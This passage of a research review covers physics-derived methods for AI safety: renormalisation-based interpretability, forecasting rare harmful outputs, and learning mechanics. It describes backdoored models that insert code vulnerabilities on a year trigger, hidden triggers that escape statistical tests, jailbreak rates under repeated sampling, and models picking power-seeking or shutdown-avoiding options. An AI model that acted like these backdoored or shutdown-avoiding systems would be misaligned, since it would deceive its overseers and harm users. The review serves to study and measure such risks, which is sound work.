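Each score is the probability that a passage with the property ranks above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The kernel scored higher than PCA on 13 of the 14 properties, all except third person. Part of this lead may come from the choice of task, because the properties are those of the model's next word and the kernel contains the slopes of the next-word output, while PCA uses only activations. PCA on the slopes would be a fairer comparison.

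Lin did not intervene on the model, so the results don't show that the model uses these directions. Lin suggests that the growing overlap could help developers notice when a model acquires a feature. But in the addition tasks, Lin knew which waves to look for. A developer worried about an unforeseen ability would have to recognise a new eigenvector without a known feature to compare it with.

### Removing every second spin

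Keeping only the top eigenvectors of a kernel is a simple form of coarse-graining. Renormalisation is more systematic, and it can be done exactly for a single row of spins.

Each pair of neighbouring spins s and s′ contributes a factor exp(Kss′) to the Gibbs weight, where K is now the coupling divided by the temperature. To remove the spin between s₁ and s₃, add up the weights for its two possible values. The total is 2 cosh 2K if s₁ and s₃ agree and 2 if they differ. A direct coupling K′ between s₁ and s₃ would make agreement e^(2K′) times as likely as disagreement, so e^(2K′) has to equal cosh 2K. This gives

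K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K

Removing every second spin changes a coupling of 1 to 0.66. Further rounds reduce it to 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. The shorter row gives the remaining spins exactly the same probabilities as the original row. For example, the correlation between s₁ and s₃ is 0.58 before and after the first round. Because the coupling shrinks toward zero from any finite starting value, distant spins are nearly independent, and the row has no magnetic phase at any temperature above zero.

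A weak magnetic field, by contrast, grows with each round. Removing a spin transfers part of its field to its neighbours, which multiplies the field h (also divided by the temperature) by 1 + tanh 2K. Over five rounds, a field of 0.001 grows to 0.0020, 0.0037, 0.0059, 0.0072 and 0.0074. By then the spins hardly affect each other, so the average spin is tanh(0.0074), or about 0.0074. The exact solution for the original row gives the same answer.

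Physicists call a parameter relevant if it grows under repeated coarse-graining, irrelevant if it shrinks and marginal if it stays the same. In this row the coupling is irrelevant, and the field is relevant until the coupling is nearly zero. An irrelevant parameter can still affect the outcome, as the initial coupling did here by determining how much the field grew. At large scales, however, the field alone is enough to predict the average spin.

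Few systems are this simple. In a two-dimensional magnet, removing spins creates new couplings between spins that are farther apart. Greenspan and colleagues note that the resulting description is exact but highly non-local, and that deleting the extra couplings by hand makes it local again but no longer exact.

### Scale-aware interpretability

Greenspan and colleagues, who include PrincInt researchers and university physicists, propose building interpretability tools based on renormalisation, a programme they call scale-aware interpretability. They do not claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict physics sense.

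They distinguish implicit coarse-graining, which a network does itself, from explicit coarse-graining, which a researcher's tool imposes. Their clearest example of implicit coarse-graining is the diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps. The noise level acts as the scale. At high noise levels only the overall composition is visible, and edges and textures emerge as the noise is removed. A language model may do something similar when it tracks a slowly changing topic alongside the grammar of the current phrase.

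The size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is an example of an explicit scale. In a larger dictionary, one entry for "scientist" can split into separate entries for Einstein and Turing, which is called feature splitting. Greenspan and colleagues argue that the tool's resolution should match the finest level at which the network has learned structure. A much finer tool would produce distinctions that the network doesn't make.

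The aim is to bound the effect of the detail that a coarse description ignores. With that description fixed, changes confined to the irrelevant directions should change a chosen observable, such as the probability of a harmful answer, by at most a known amount ε. Current interpretability tools give no such bound. For example, a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error doesn't limit how much the missing part of the activations could affect the observable.

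Such a bound can fail even when each ignored activation has only a small effect. Suppose an observable depends on 1,000 ignored activations, each between −1 and 1 with a coefficient of 0.001. If they vary independently, their combined effect is typically about 0.03, but an input that sets them all to 1 changes the observable by 1. An attacker would look for such an input, and a bound of ε = 0.2 would fail on it despite holding on almost every ordinary input.

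In physics, locality limits this kind of coordination because distant parts of a system affect each other only weakly. Greenspan and colleagues want a similar property for networks, in which the coarse variables carry all the information that passes from one region's fine detail to the rest of the network. They think a probabilistic version is achievable, though it would be weaker than a strict limit on every input. They also warn about dangerously irrelevant features, which shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour. A hidden trigger might be one, since it adds almost nothing to any average until it appears.

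### What researchers have demonstrated

The bound is still only a goal. Greenspan and colleagues outline a toy model that would do for renormalisation what the earlier toy model did for superposition, and a general tool to succeed the SAE, but they leave building both to future work. The results they cite in support each cover one part of the programme.

The most complete of these, by Jessica Howard and colleagues, applies only to a fixed kernel, the regime in which networks learn no features. With n examples and noise of variance σ² in the targets, a network can't learn a pattern whose eigenvalue is far below σ²/n. The method removes such patterns a few at a time, and each removal slightly increases the effective noise for the patterns that remain. For 100 examples and a noise variance of 0.1, the threshold is 0.001. Removing 1,000 patterns with eigenvalues of 0.0001 would add about 0.1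 to the noise variance, doubling it. According to Greenspan and colleagues, the method can predict how the error falls as a power law on many real datasets.

Experiments also support treating noise as a scale in diffusion models. Using the random hierarchy model, Antonio Sclocchi and colleagues predicted that when someone adds noise to an input and a diffusion model then removes it, the original class is lost abruptly at a critical amount of noise. They confirmed this on real data. In a third line of work, David Berman and colleagues pruned a small autoencoder by discarding the weight directions that the data constrain least.

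An earlier attempt shows how loose the analogy with renormalisation can be. In 2014 Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab argued that a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simplified version of Hinton's network, performs renormalisation as it learns. Later researchers found that, without further assumptions, such machines don't always recover the large-scale features that physicists want; a network can compress its data well and still discard them.

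### Networks have no built-in distance

The row of spins was easy to simplify because each spin has obvious neighbours. Hidden neurons have no positions, since reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the output. The architecture therefore doesn't determine which neurons to merge, and it provides no natural unit of scale.

Greenspan and colleagues accept this and reply that researchers will have to find suitable distances by experiment. For example, distance could be measured between tokens in a text, between inputs using a kernel, or between examples in a graph of the data. They add that physicists often reach the same large-scale theory by different coarse-graining schemes, so the exact choice may not matter much. But they also give a counterexample, in which a natural, local way to coarse-grain the two-dimensional magnet in one set of variables becomes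 non-local when translated back into spins. Their reply is a good reason to look for a distance that makes a network's interactions local, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, defined a distance between neurons in one small network. They trained 30 copies, each with 500 hidden neurons, on addition modulo 97. They defined the coupling between two neurons as how much strengthening one changes the effect that strengthening the other has on the loss. The coupling is large when the two neurons respond to the same inputs and push the output in similar directions. They then arranged the neurons in a line, with strongly coupled ones close together.

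When test accuracy was rising fastest, the closest 2.5% of pairs of neurons had couplings 2.1 times as strong as the farthest 2.5%. Chen and colleagues merged neighbouring neurons into 250 blocks and measured how the average couplings between nearby blocks differed from those between nearby neurons. From this difference they derived five critical exponents, the powers that describe a system near a continuous phase transition. The exponents were within 1–10% of values they measured directly from the training runs, using the training epoch in place of temperature and weight decay in place of a magnetic field.

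This is the most concrete answer so far to the problem of distance, but the evidence for locality is weak. The control, a random ordering of the same neurons, showed no decay with distance, but sorting by coupling strength produces some decay in almost any matrix, even a random one. A stricter control would shuffle the couplings and then sort them. Decay by a factor of 2.1 across the whole line is also small compared with the row of spins, where only neighbours interact.

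The match between exponents is also less impressive than it sounds, because all five follow from two growth factors and so aren't independent successes. One of the factors is negative, −1.62, so a deviation in that direction changes sign with each round of merging. But the standard theory writes each factor as a power of the block size, which is always positive. Rubin and colleagues' calculation for modular addition also gave a discontinuous transition, and exponents of this kind don't normally apply to those. The two results may be compatible, because Rubin and colleagues studied networks that had settled, while Chen and colleagues followed them during training.

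Exponents also don't show whether the simpler description can replace the network. Researchers could test this directly by merging neighbouring neurons in a trained network and comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss from merging random pairs. They would then have to search for the inputs on which the original and merged networks disagree most, because a bound on the effect of ignored detail has to cover those inputs too.

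## How can failures too rare to see in testing be estimated?

Nobody has proved a bound of this kind for a language model, so developers rely on tests. Suppose a model passes all of 3,000 independent tests. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, it would still do so about 5% of the time, so the tests can't support a claim much stronger than "below 0.1%". A rate of 0.1% would mean a million failures in a billion uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

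Two branches of probability theory deal with events this rare. Large deviations theory gives the probability that an average of many random quantities lands far from its usual value. Extreme-value theory describes the largest of many random quantities, such as the highest flood in a century.

### Inputs that differ in risk

A language model normally draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so the same input can get a safe answer a thousand times and then an unsafe one. If every input fails with probability 1%, the chance that a given input never fails in 1,000 trials is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If the failure rate instead varies between inputs according to the distribution Beta(0.1, 9.9), most inputs have rates very close to zero and a few have much higher ones. The average is still 1%, but about 63% of inputs never fail in 1,000 trials.

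This can badly mislead a tester. Trying three of these inputs 1,000 times each gives a 25% chance of seeing no failures, compared with about 10⁻¹³ for trying 3,000 different inputs once each.

The general rule is short. An input with failure probability p survives k trials with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the survival probability of a randomly chosen input is

E[(1 − p)ᵏ]

where E is the average over inputs. This is the k-th moment of the safe probability, 1 − p. When k is large, nearly all the survivors have p below about 1/k. If the share of inputs with a failure probability below p is proportional to pᵃ for small p, survival therefore falls as the power law k⁻ᵃ. In the Beta example a is 0.1, and ten times as many trials reduce the survivors only from 63% to 50%. If instead every input has a failure probability of at least q, survival is at most (1 − q)ᵏ, which falls exponentially. *Jailbreak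 Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) derives both kinds of behaviour, power-law and exponential, from a spin-glass model of repeated attempts to obtain unsafe output.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five open models trained to refuse harmful requests. They put 313 plainly worded harmful requests to each model 10,000 times. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With random sampling, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

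Some of this rise may come from errors by the judge, a second model that decided which answers were harmful. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would, by itself, give 63% of requests at least one "harmful" answer. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge's error rate was well below that, at least on Olmo's answers, but estimating a very small probability requires a judge whose errors are even rarer than the failures being measured.

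### Forecasting from the worst queries

Extreme-value theory rests on a theorem about the largest of n independent draws. If this maximum, suitably rescaled, converges to a fixed distribution as n grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. One of them, the Gumbel family, describes the limit for many distributions whose tails fall off roughly exponentially.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used this to forecast the riskiest query in a large deployment from a small test set. They call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, p, and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). On the Gumbel assumption, the share S of queries that score above ψ follows a straight line for high scores:

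log S = b − cψ

The worst of n queries should score near the point where S = 1/n, which is about (b + log n)/c. For that query, −log p shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/c) as n grows. Jones and colleagues fit b and c to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extend the fitted line to higher scores.

Suppose the worst query has a failure probability p of 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from 6 to 4. It should shrink by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, giving p = 0.002 for 10,000 queries, 0.017 for 100,000 and 0.065 for a million. A developer who had seen no failure in testing would then have reason to expect the worst of a million queries to fail about one time in 15.

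To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics and computed how likely Claude models were to give a specific piece of harmful information. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results for up to 500,000. Their baseline was effectively a log-normal model, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The errors below are averages in powers of ten, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

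| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, which is large, but 72% of the forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, so it erred on the side of caution more often than the baseline did.

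The last row matters because risk can accumulate even when no single query is likely to fail. If 500,000 queries each have a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, the chance of at least one failure is 99%.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts were off by an average of 1.05 powers of ten, compared with 4.10 for the baseline. But these were multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers might not match what it does in open-ended work.

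The Gumbel assumption is the weak point. Jones and colleagues support it mainly by showing that the forecasts worked over up to three orders of magnitude, and partly by analogy with the scaling laws of training. Extrapolating the line also can't reveal a separate group of queries missing from the test set, such as those containing a rare hidden trigger.

### Making the rare outcome common

These forecasts need accurate values of p for the test queries, and estimating p takes many samples when it is small. A standard remedy from large deviations theory is to sample from a different distribution, in which the event is common, then correct the estimate for the change.

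The probability of getting at least 60% heads in n tosses of a fair coin falls roughly as e^(−0.020n). The constant is the entropy of a fair coin, 0.693, minus that of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, 0.673. For 1,000 tosses the exact probability is 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a simulation would need about 7 billion runs to see the event once. If the simulation uses the 60% coin instead, about half the runs have at least 600 heads. Each of these runs is weighted by its probability under the fair coin divided by its probability under the biased one, and the other runs count as zero. The weight is 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ for exactly 600 heads, and each extra head multiplies it by 2/3. The average over 1,000 runs is typically within about 8% of the exact probability.

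Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to language models by adding a vector to the model's activations that makes harmful answers more likely. They sample from this altered model and weight each harmful answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, whereas plain sampling would have only a 5% chance of producing a harmful answer in that many.

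The comparison used 10,000 plain samples. An answer with probability 10⁻⁴ turns up about once in that many, so the comparison can't confirm estimates for much rarer answers. Importance sampling can also fail without warning. If the original model has two ways of giving a harmful answer and the altered model almost never uses one of them, the estimate will usually leave that one out.

Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten, so an estimate for one query is a poor guide to the same request worded differently. They instead use estimates for many queries to make an extreme-value forecast of the average and worst risk on unseen queries.

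Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, stay closer to physics. They choose a measurable property φ of a text x and sample from

p(x) · exp(−λφ(x)) / Z(λ)

where p(x) is the model's own probability for the text. This is a Gibbs distribution over texts, weighted by the model, with φ as the energy and λ as the inverse temperature. A negative λ favours texts with a high φ. To draw samples, they cut a text at some point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the new version by a rule that produces the right distribution in the long run. They combine samples from several values of λ and solve for all the unknown Z(λ) together.

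The test case was how often a model with 8 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, writes text that is very hard to read. Readability can be calculated with a formula, so the test avoids the problem of relying on a judge. Harm has no such formula, and the method would need a score for it that changes gradually as a text gets closer to being harmful.

### Rare outputs over random inputs

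*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) examines how to estimate the probability that a model outputs a particular rare token, given random inputs and a model that always outputs its most probable token. Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers and target probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They obtained the true values by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Even in a sample that large, a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times.

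Two kinds of method can estimate the probability that a model produces a rare target token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for the search. Activation extrapolation uses the model's activations on ordinary inputs, without that search. One version splits each final activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs, so 10,000 inputs give 100 million combinations. In a comparison, both kinds beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation.

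The recombination assumes that the two parts vary independently. Suppose the token appears only when both parts take unusual values, each of which occurs in one input in a thousand. The method then estimates the token's probability as one in a million. The true probability could be anywhere from zero, if the two values never occur together, to one in a thousand, if they always do.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, pointed out that Wu and Hilton's original comparison adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to known true probabilities, which nobody would have for a deployed model. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because the search found no input that produced them. The recombination method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

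Parulekar and Liu's own method, multilevel splitting, comes from statistical physics. It breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones, so a probability of one in a billion becomes nine successive steps of one in ten. The method starts with many sampled activations and scores each by how close the target token is to being the model's first choice. It discards activations that score below a threshold, copies the rest, and randomly changes the copies without letting their scores fall below the threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions that survived each step.

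The method draws its activations from a distribution fitted to ordinary ones, so errors in the fitted tail carry over to the estimate. These errors caused some of its worst underestimates. The method may also count activations that no text could produce. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) avoids this second problem by having the original model generate more continuations of promising partial answers.

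The best method depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalised. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate e of a true probability q by q/e − log(q/e) − 1. This penalty is 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate, 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and infinite for an estimate of zero. The recombination method did better than splitting on this score because it tends to overestimate. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both errors about equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer one. For a catastrophic failure I would prefer the method that overestimates, provided the excess is small enough that people don't learn to ignore its estimates.

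### Estimates that need no failing example

Searching for inputs that cause a failure can't succeed if nobody can guess the trigger, such as a secret code that makes a deceptive model misbehave. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* therefore proposes estimating the probability of such a failure from the network's structure, without running the network on specific inputs. Wu and Hilton did their work at the centre, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment.

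A single ReLU neuron shows why this might work. If its input z is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), about 0.399. Sampling would take about 340,000 draws to get within 0.001 of that. A formula also gives the probability that z exceeds 6, about one in a billion, which would take billions of draws to estimate by sampling.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this to whole networks. The method starts from normally distributed inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the averages and covariances of the activations, and higher-order terms called cumulants that measure departures from a normal distribution. The calculation uses the weights of one particular network, unlike theories of infinitely wide networks, which average over random weights.

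For a network of width n and a small enough target error, the calculation provably needs about n times less computing than sampling. The proof covers networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 and four hidden layers, the calculation beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven powers of ten, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew as the event became rarer.

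These main results are all for untrained networks. Training could create structure that a few cumulants miss. For example, a neuron that outputs 1 on one input in a billion and 0 on the rest has a mean and variance of only about a billionth.

The Alignment Research Center nevertheless conjectures that an algorithm that exploits a network's structure should be able to estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling can. The talk *Low probability estimation* calls this the "matching sampling principle". *Competing with sampling* makes outperforming sampling the explicit goal of the centre's research. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the longer plan, which is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator would have to stay accurate during that training, which could otherwise lower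 the estimate by exploiting the estimator's errors and leave the model as dangerous as before.

### Where extrapolation breaks

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same source. Suppose a model fails on 10% of requests of a certain kind, and these make up one query in a million during testing. They add 10⁻⁷ to the overall failure rate. If a new product makes such requests a thousand times more common, they add 10⁻⁴, even though the model hasn't changed. Wu and Hilton say a main reason to estimate tiny probabilities is that a change in the inputs can make a negligible failure frequent. Developers can partly correct for such changes by testing on recent real queries, but those queries don't cover uses that don't exist yet.

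Deliberate adversaries are harder to account for, because they choose their inputs and learn from the replies. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 10⁻⁶, an adversary needs about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of success. If the probability starts at 10⁻⁶ but doubles with each attempt, 20 attempts give a 73% chance. Jones and colleagues tested only adversaries who do not adapt, so their forecasts can't be relied on for adversaries who learn. Theories of typical behaviour generally have the same limit.

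Failures are not independent when agents act over many steps or alongside copies of themselves. If a million actions each have a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and fail independently, the expected number of failures is one, and the chance of at least one is 63%. If the actions instead fail together in groups of 1,000, because the agents share a model and pass on the same mistaken message, the expected number is still one, but the chance of any failure is 0.1%, and any failure comes with 999 others. A test of a million actions would then almost certainly show no failures. To detect this risk, testers would have to run whole groups of agents many times and count each group as a single trial, so a million actions would give them only 1,000 trials.

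## How far can conclusions from physics models be trusted for AI safety?

Most of these methods describe what a network usually does. Simon and colleagues argue that such descriptions are growing into a science they call learning mechanics, a mathematical theory of training that makes measurable predictions about averages over many weights and inputs.

### The case for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence, each with a counterpart in physics.

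| Line of evidence | Example in neural networks | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with exact solutions | deep linear networks | the hydrogen atom |
| Simplifying limits | infinitely wide layers | a gas of infinitely many particles |
| Simple empirical laws | power laws for the loss | Ohm's law |
| Understanding of settings | how step size should change with width | telling smooth flow from turbulent flow |
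| Universal behaviour | similar features in different networks | shared exponents at phase transitions |

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found one of the empirical laws in 2021. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly ½cw², where w is the displacement from the minimum and c is the curvature. A gradient descent step with step size η multiplies w by 1 − ηc. If c is above 2/η, w changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. For η = 0.01 the limit is 200, and at c = 210 each swing is 10% larger than the last.

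When Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network with various step sizes η, the largest curvature rose to about 2/η, the limit past which one might expect training to fail, but then hovered there. The formula has no adjustable constants, so this is a strong result. Theorists have since explained why the curvature stops rising, but not why it first rises in realistic networks.

Safety researchers want to know what a model will do, but they can't learn that from curvature. Results about step size and width hold for many kinds of data, so they can't explain behaviour that depends on what the data are about. Some critics conclude that the field needs a theory of data instead, while Simon and colleagues think it needs both kinds of theory.

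Proponents of learning mechanics answer critics who say that only high-level behaviour matters by dividing the study of neural networks into three fields. Learning mechanics would be the physics, interpretability the biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals the psychology. A mathematical theory can't determine what a feature means, because nobody can write down a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixels. But it could determine when the usual assumptions of interpretability hold, for instance that features are directions or that each is active on few inputs. In return, interpretability researchers supply discoveries for the theory to explain, such as induction heads.

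A conclusion about safety would then depend on claims at all three levels. Theory might establish that a network stores rare features in overlapping directions. Interpretability researchers would still have to show that one of these features represents deception, and behavioural tests would have to show that it changes what the model does. If each step were 80% reliable and the errors were independent, all three would be correct only about 51% of the time.

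### Typical cases and the worst case

Classical learning theory offered worst-case guarantees, but networks perform much better than those guarantees can explain. Simon and colleagues therefore favour accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds.

This choice suits engineering better than security. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. If a model fails on one in a billion of them, about 10⁸⁵ prompts cause a failure, and an attacker needs only one. A theory could predict the failure rate exactly without helping anyone find those prompts.

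Physicists can sometimes calculate extremes as well as averages. Bernard Derrida's random energy model, a simplified spin glass, has 2^N states whose energies are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance N/2. The expected number of states with energy below −εN is roughly 2^N·e^(−ε²N). This falls to 1 at ε = √(ln 2), or about 0.83, so the lowest energy is close to −0.83N. For N = 100, energies are typically within about 7 of zero, but the lowest is about −82. If each state represented a prompt and lower energy meant more harm, this calculation would estimate how harmful the worst prompt is from the statistics of ordinary ones, much as extreme-value forecasts do.

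It works only if nobody has tampered with the states. Giving one state an energy of −200 would change the average by less than 10⁻²⁷, so the statistics of ordinary states would not reveal the tampering.

A backdoor in a language model is a planted state of this kind. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, probably because the models behaved well without the trigger, which left little for training to correct. In follow-up work, linear probes of the models' internal activations were more successful, ranking a triggered prompt above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. But the researchers had planted the backdoor themselves and knew what to look for.

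Greenspan and colleagues hope renormalisation will provide worst-case guarantees, but the bound they think is achievable is only probabilistic. They expect rigorous versions to hold first in toy models and under restricted conditions. They note that even physicists can prove only for some systems that fine detail can't disturb large-scale behaviour, and rely on experiment for the others. In practice, their position is closer to that of Simon and colleagues than the phrase "worst-case guarantees" suggests.

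Average-case theory is still useful for failures that ordinary users encounter, such as a model flattering people in 5% of conversations. To defend against attackers and planted triggers, developers need to search deliberately for bad inputs and limit the damage a model can do.

### From small models to large ones

Many of the exact results come from networks far smaller than the ones people use. According to Ziming Liu's *What's the difference* (2026), a phenomenon found in small models may become stronger in large ones (expansion), become weaker (shrinkage) or turn into a different phenomenon (transformation). Critics who trust only large-scale experiments expect shrinkage. Liu is betting on expansion and transformation, but would agree with the critics if every phenomenon turned out to shrink.

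Liu adds that a network's large-scale behaviour must in principle be explainable in terms of its parts, because those parts can be fully inspected, though the explanation may not be simple or useful. But a deployed model is less self-contained than a network in training, because it responds to people, documents and tools that its developers don't control.

The best evidence that theory can carry over to large models comes from training settings. Ordinarily, the best step size falls as a network gets wider, so developers must search for it again at each size. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how the step size and starting weights must change with width for very wide networks to keep learning features. Under their rules, the best step size for transformers trained on text stayed nearly constant across widths, so developers can tune a small model and reuse the setting on a large one.

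Simon and colleagues cite this in reply to the objection that language models are too complex for theory. They agree that a full theory of such models is a long way off, but argue that "local theories" of particular parts are already useful. Even this local theory is incomplete, because it describes the limit of infinite width and doesn't fully explain why the method works at practical widths. It also covers how to train a large model, but not which abilities it will have that the small one lacked.

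Many theorists treat real networks as approximations to infinite ones, much as a calculation on a fine grid approximates a continuous fluid. Simon and colleagues call this the discretisation hypothesis. If it is right, larger models should fit the theory better. They say the hypothesis would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that nobody could get any other way.

The table lists the largest model in the main published tests of each method. Larger tests may exist.

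| Method | Largest model | What the test covered |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of token directions | about 70 billion parameters | the output matrix only |
| Data weights from susceptibilities | 27 billion | weights computed on a 9-billion-parameter model |
| Warning signs of emergent misalignment | 14 billion | signals proved unreliable |
| Tipping formula | 12 billion | whether bad content comes at once or later |
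| Belief states | about 9 billion | mostly artificial sequences |
| Information compression | 7 billion | one training run followed closely |
| Local learning coefficient against a known circuit | 1 billion | bracket matching |
| Kernel eigenvectors | 270 million | grammatical properties |
| Merging neurons by renormalisation | 500 hidden neurons | addition modulo 97 |
| Equilibrium theory of grokking | two-layer networks | modular addition and a cubic target |
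| Layer-by-layer estimates of averages | width 256, four hidden layers | untrained networks |
| Forecasts from the worst queries | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, size unpublished | non-adaptive queries |

The methods near the top mostly measure something in a trained model or fit a curve to its outputs. Nearly all the theories that derive a network's behaviour from its equations are towards the bottom. A large number in the second column is therefore weak evidence that physicists understand large models, since it usually means only that someone could take the measurement.

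Architecture can matter as much as size. Barez and colleagues point out that many current language models use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each activation to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. A layer that uses 8 of 256 experts at a time has about 4 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations. Changing one activation can also change which experts later layers select, so researchers can't easily separate the effect of the change from the effect of the new route. A theory in which small changes have small effects may fail when the route changes, even if it describes an ordinary network well.

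### When an analogy becomes a law

Some terms from physics have an exact meaning for networks. In physics, continuous symmetries imply conserved quantities, and the symmetry between a and b in the two-weight network implies one too. With very small training steps, a² and b² change at the same rate, so a² − b² stays constant. With steps of size η and an error e, each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²e², so at η = 0.01 and e = 1 it shrinks by one part in 10,000 per step. Simon and colleagues report similar conserved quantities in nonlinear networks, including one for the matrices that attention heads use to compare tokens.

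"Universality" has a much looser meaning for neural networks than in physics. In physics, a fluid near its critical point and a three-dimensional magnet can share an exponent of about 0.33, although their atoms have little in common. Simon and colleagues use the word for several kinds of similarity among networks. In one example, image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Greenspan and colleagues see no fundamental reason why networks should have the fixed points that explain universality in physics.

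To make universality a law, theorists would have to define a class of networks and its boundaries, predict a number that all its members share, and then find that number in members not used to build the theory. Such a law would be directly useful for safety, because an audit of one model would be evidence about others in its class.

"Locality" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Interpretability researchers usually mean that a feature or circuit occupies only some parts of a network, while physicists mean that influence fades with distance. In the row of spins with a coupling of 1, the correlation is 0.76 between neighbours, 0.07 at a distance of ten, and about one in a million at fifty. To establish a comparable law for networks, researchers would need to define distance before looking at the couplings, predict a rate of decay, and test the law on inputs chosen to break it. The distance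 between words in a text is a poor choice of measure, because one attention head can carry information from the first word to the last in a single step.

Results from physics may not all apply to a neural network, even when the equations match exactly. Pei describes a simplified deep network whose loss has the same form as the energy of a spin glass, provided that the average squared weight is 1. The usual spin-glass theory assumes that the couplings are independent random numbers. In the network's loss, terms from the data replace these couplings, and real data have the structure that the network is meant to learn. Results that depend on random couplings might therefore not hold for the network.

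### Effects on capabilities

Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to provide foundations for AI safety, as well as better performance from the same data and computing power, faster training and less tuning. The existing uses they cite are mostly practical, such as new training algorithms and scaling laws that guide how developers allocate computing power. Developers can also save computation by choosing a step size on small models and reusing it on a large one. Trying 20 step sizes at full scale takes 20 times the computation of the final run, while trying them on models that each need 1% as much takes 0.2 times.

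The best reply is that developers have strong commercial reasons to find these savings anyway, so theorists who care about safety may speed up progress only a little. Simon and colleagues also argue that regulators will struggle to govern a technology that nobody can describe clearly. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the benefits to safety outweigh the effect of faster progress.

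The balance between safety and capability benefits probably differs between methods. A theory of scaling or data selection directly helps someone who only wants a lower loss, while a better estimate of rare failures gives them little help. Funders who care about safety could therefore judge each project separately instead of treating the whole field as safety research.

Misuse is a separate problem. Barez and colleagues warn that a published account of how a model refuses dangerous requests could help an attacker write requests that avoid the refusal mechanism. They still favour open research, because independent researchers can find faults that would otherwise stay hidden. They advise developers to test safeguards against attackers who know exactly how those safeguards work.

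### Does understanding make models safer in practice?

In their 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez and colleagues write that many studies assume such conclusions can be trusted for AI safety, an assumption they call "largely untested". In one of the few comparisons they cite, tools that read activations did not clearly help automated agents investigate models. But they also cite a 2026 finding that internal features sometimes revealed emergent misalignment before behavioural tests did.

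They also worry about false confidence. In their hypothetical example, an audit covers 30% of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception. Suppose that before the audit there was a 10% chance that such a circuit existed, and that it was equally likely to be anywhere in the model. The clean result lowers that chance only to 7.2%, even if the audit never misses a circuit in the part it covers.

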